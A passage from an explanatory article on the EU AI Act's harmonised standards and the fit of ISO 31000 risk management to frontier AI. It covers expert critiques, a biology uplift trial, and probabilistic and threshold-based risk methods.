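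The new schedule is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, a risk management standard published at the end of March 2027 would be cited in the Official Journal around the start of July, five months before providers of hiring models have to comply. If the standard is late again, Article 9 will still apply, though the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in some cases, including when a harmonised standard is delayed.

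There is also a dispute about who writes the standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. The Commission told the group in August 2025 that it held no documents showing those affiliations. It later described standardisation to the Ombudsman as a private activity, in which Commission officials observe and advise but do not draft.

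The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked for these standards to be developed more openly. Her suggestions are for the Commission, which can press the standards bodies to be more open but does not run them.

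The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC leaves out the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. If a supplier builds a hiring tool on one of these models, the new standards should apply to the tool, but they will not cover the model developer's separate duties. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any standards for those duties by October 2026. Instead, it refers model developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

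## How well does the generic process fit AI?

The generic process gives an AI developer a sensible order of work, but it helps much less with estimating the risk from a very capable system or deciding how much of that risk to accept. Some of the criticism concerns ISO's definition of risk and applies equally outside AI. Another question is whether following ISO 31000 improves results in any industry. The criticism most specific to AI comes from researchers who have worked through the process step by step for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

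### A definition that depends on objectives

Aven (2011) argued in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* that the vocabulary behind ISO 31000 fails to define many key terms consistently or meaningfully. Aven mainly criticised the definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and returned to it in a two-page article, *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017), while ISO was revising the standard.

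One difficulty is the word "effect". If a baker doesn't know whether the oven will last the night, the effect of that uncertainty could be a missed delivery, lost sleep or the cost of a second oven. Most people would call only the missed delivery the risk, and a breakdown would cause it whether or not the baker was uncertain.

The definition also seems to imply that there is no risk where nobody has set any objectives. Suppose a student trains a model that imitates voices and puts it online with no particular aim. A fraudster uses it to pose as a pensioner's grandson and steals €8,000. The pensioner was at risk from the day the model went online, whatever the student wanted. A definition based on the possible consequences for things people value, and the uncertainty about those consequences, would cover this risk directly.

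ISO's definition of risk does not specify whose objectives count, so it can cover the risk to the pensioner, who wanted to keep the money. But an organisation using the process starts from its own objectives and has to think of adding other people's. A company in the student's position could do so by adopting safety as an objective from the list in ISO/IEC 23894. It would still be less likely to think of voice fraud if it did not know that its model could imitate voices. The definition therefore works better for effects a company can foresee than for abilities nobody has noticed yet.

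### Does following ISO 31000 help?

John Adams, a British writer on risk, complains in the undated blog post *ISO 31000* that the 2009 edition never made clear what a risk manager should do. Adams counted 34 uses of "appropriate" in 26 pages and compared such words to Rorschach inkblots, in which different people see different things. One company might read "appropriate resources" as a full-time team and another as one afternoon a month.

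ISO 31000 is meant for bakeries as well as banks, so it has to leave such amounts open. But this makes it hard to measure whether the standard works, because there are no ISO 31000 certificates and researchers must first decide which companies have followed it. Careful companies may also be more likely to adopt the standard, and they would probably have had fewer accidents without it.

Serious accidents are rare, which makes the standard's effect even harder to measure. Suppose 1% of companies have a serious accident each year and following the standard halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need to track about 4,700 companies that follow the standard and 4,700 that don't for a year.

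Supporters tend to argue from experience instead. McGarr's claim that the generic approach had worked in every sector is one example. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise want AI developers to learn from the "tried and tested" practices of other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. However, those industries use much more than a generic process. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, whereas ISO 31000 contains no such limit. Aviation's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that ISO 31000 alone is effective. These arguments make a benefit plausible but don't show how large it is.

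### Where frontier AI causes trouble

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow the steps of ISO 31000 and list unsolved problems at each. They sort the problems into three classes:

- Experts do not yet agree on the science or the technique.
- Frontier AI, or the way developers manage it, conflicts with established risk management.
- Experts agree on what to do, but organisations do not do it, or do it badly.

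A problem's class suggests its remedy. More research could settle a scientific disagreement, while a failure to apply agreed practice calls for better incentives or enforcement. Nearly half of the 39 problems are conflicts with established risk management, about a third are failures of implementation, and about a fifth are disagreements among experts. These shares suggest that stricter compliance with existing standards would leave many of the problems unsolved, but they do not measure how badly the process fits, because the list is meant to be illustrative.

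The first difficulty is setting the scope. The company in the hiring example could limit its assessment to the first screening of applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the model's uses. Customers may use it to plan lessons, check contracts or run a call centre. Some will train it further for their own purposes, which makes it unclear where the developer's responsibility ends. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a conflict with established risk management. They also note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which they class as a failure of implementation.

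When identifying risks, engineers often look for departures from a known design. In a hazard and operability study of a chemical plant, they ask of each part what would happen if there were no flow, more flow or less flow than intended. A language model has no comparable design, because it learns many abilities from its training data without anyone specifying them. Developers can test for the abilities they suspect, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability, and a later user may bring it out with better tools or more attempts. Incident databases are of limited help because they rely largely on voluntary reports, and past incidents may not resemble future ones.

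To analyse risk, the developer needs to know how likely each harm is. A baker can count past breakdowns, but nobody has a comparable record of people losing control of advanced AI systems. Developers mostly test what a model can do, which only partly determines how likely harm is. A model might provide enough virology to help someone make a weapon, but the danger also depends on who wants one and whether they have a laboratory. Analysts can ask experts to estimate the missing figures, but researchers have done little work on how reliable such estimates are for frontier AI. According to Ziosi and colleagues, experts have not yet agreed on how to build sufficiently complete risk models from so little history.

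At the evaluation step, other industries can often compare the estimated risk with a numerical limit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger certain measures when a model can do a certain dangerous task. These thresholds do not measure how probable the harm is. Some developers treat reaching a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards.

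Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. Suppose each of ten successive models is 5% riskier than the one before, and every developer considers that increase small enough to accept. The tenth model is then 63% riskier than the original baseline.

Finally, developers cannot be sure how well their mitigations work. Machine unlearning, for example, is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model. It suppresses the ability in most situations, but determined users can bring it back with carefully chosen prompts or further training, and experts do not yet agree on how to make unlearning last. Other safeguards have similar weaknesses. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A developer that treats such controls as permanent may record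 a residual risk far below the real one.

### Why borrow from a safety guide?

Ziosi and colleagues keep the structure of ISO 31000 because they want new AI practices to line up with established risk management. For the content, they give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps standards writers deal with safety. The guide uses the product-safety sense of risk, as the draft standard for Article 9 does. ISO 31000's broader definition allows a developer to weigh a model's expected profits against the danger to other people, while Guide 51 deals only with the danger.

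Like Article 9, Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk. It puts inherently safe design ahead of protective devices and information for users, because devices can fail and users can ignore instructions. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to inherently safe design may be filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests that filtering can work for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, so the highest-ranked option is not always available.

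ISO 31000 lists seven treatment options, including sharing a risk and retaining it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out transferring and accepting risk as treatments because neither reduces harm. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, protects a developer's finances but leaves the people its model might injure in as much danger as before. Under their approach, a developer may still release a model whose risk meets the criteria, but it may not respond to an excessive risk by simply accepting it. This rule suits frontier AI better than ISO's full list does, because many of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no contract with the developer and no say in its decisions.

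### What it takes to get evidence

Better evidence would make risk analysis easier, but collecting it can take months. One common fear is that language models will help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this fear in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and language models with the safety filters off, and 76 to have the internet alone.

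Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. In the group with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with language models. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

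This leaves a risk analyst with a wide range of possible effects, from a moderate hindrance to more than double the success rate. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a precise result would have covered only some of the steps between using a language model and having a weapon.

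The trial took 39 four-hour sessions and more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, excluding staff hours. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 six weeks after the trial began and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so most of the trial used older models. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI, partly because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

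### Adding what is missing

One could accept all of this and still recommend ISO 31000, because its principles include customising the process and acknowledging the limits of the available information, and it leaves the choice of techniques open. A developer would have to find out what its model can do and decide how much risk is acceptable whether or not it used the standard.

This is a good answer to the objection that the steps themselves are wrong. It also means the quality of the result depends heavily on the techniques a developer adds. Two groups of researchers have proposed such techniques.

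Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a method that engineers use to estimate rare accidents in nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. A simple scenario has three:

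P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

With invented figures of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.25, the probability is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 over the assessment period. The assessors place this in one of nine likelihood bands and the harm in one of six severity levels, then use a table to convert the combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. If they disagree widely, they compare their reasons, and the team then keeps the highest estimate that remains. The summary also shows the highest level in each group of scenarios, so that a severe risk is still visible when levels are averaged.

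The assessors have to record their evidence and assumptions, so an outsider can challenge a particular step. But where there is no data, the probabilities are still expert guesses. If each of the three figures above could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37. The headline result also gives only the highest level, so ten scenarios at level 6 produce the same result as one. A separate table shows how many scenarios there are at each combination of severity and likelihood, so readers need to look at both. Experts who reviewed the method also suggested exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin.

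Campos and colleagues focus on keeping risk below a limit, called the risk tolerance, which the developer sets first. The developer then pairs a danger threshold with the level of protection required once a model reaches it. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, requires a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

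Any two of the tolerance, the danger threshold and the required protection determine the third. A developer with a low tolerance and weak protection therefore has to limit what its models can do. If it cannot provide the required protection, it must pause development, whereas ISO 31000 only lists stopping as one option among several. The developer does most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to release the model. Setting the thresholds early should also make it harder to loosen them quietly after a model has crossed one.

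Someone still has to choose the 1% and the $500 million. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do this through a democratic process, and that developers should set and document their own tolerance until then. They suggest using structured surveys of experts to decide whether a score of 60% corresponds to that level of risk. They acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that the chosen protection keeps the risk below the tolerance, so a developer could meet every threshold and still unknowingly exceed its own tolerance.
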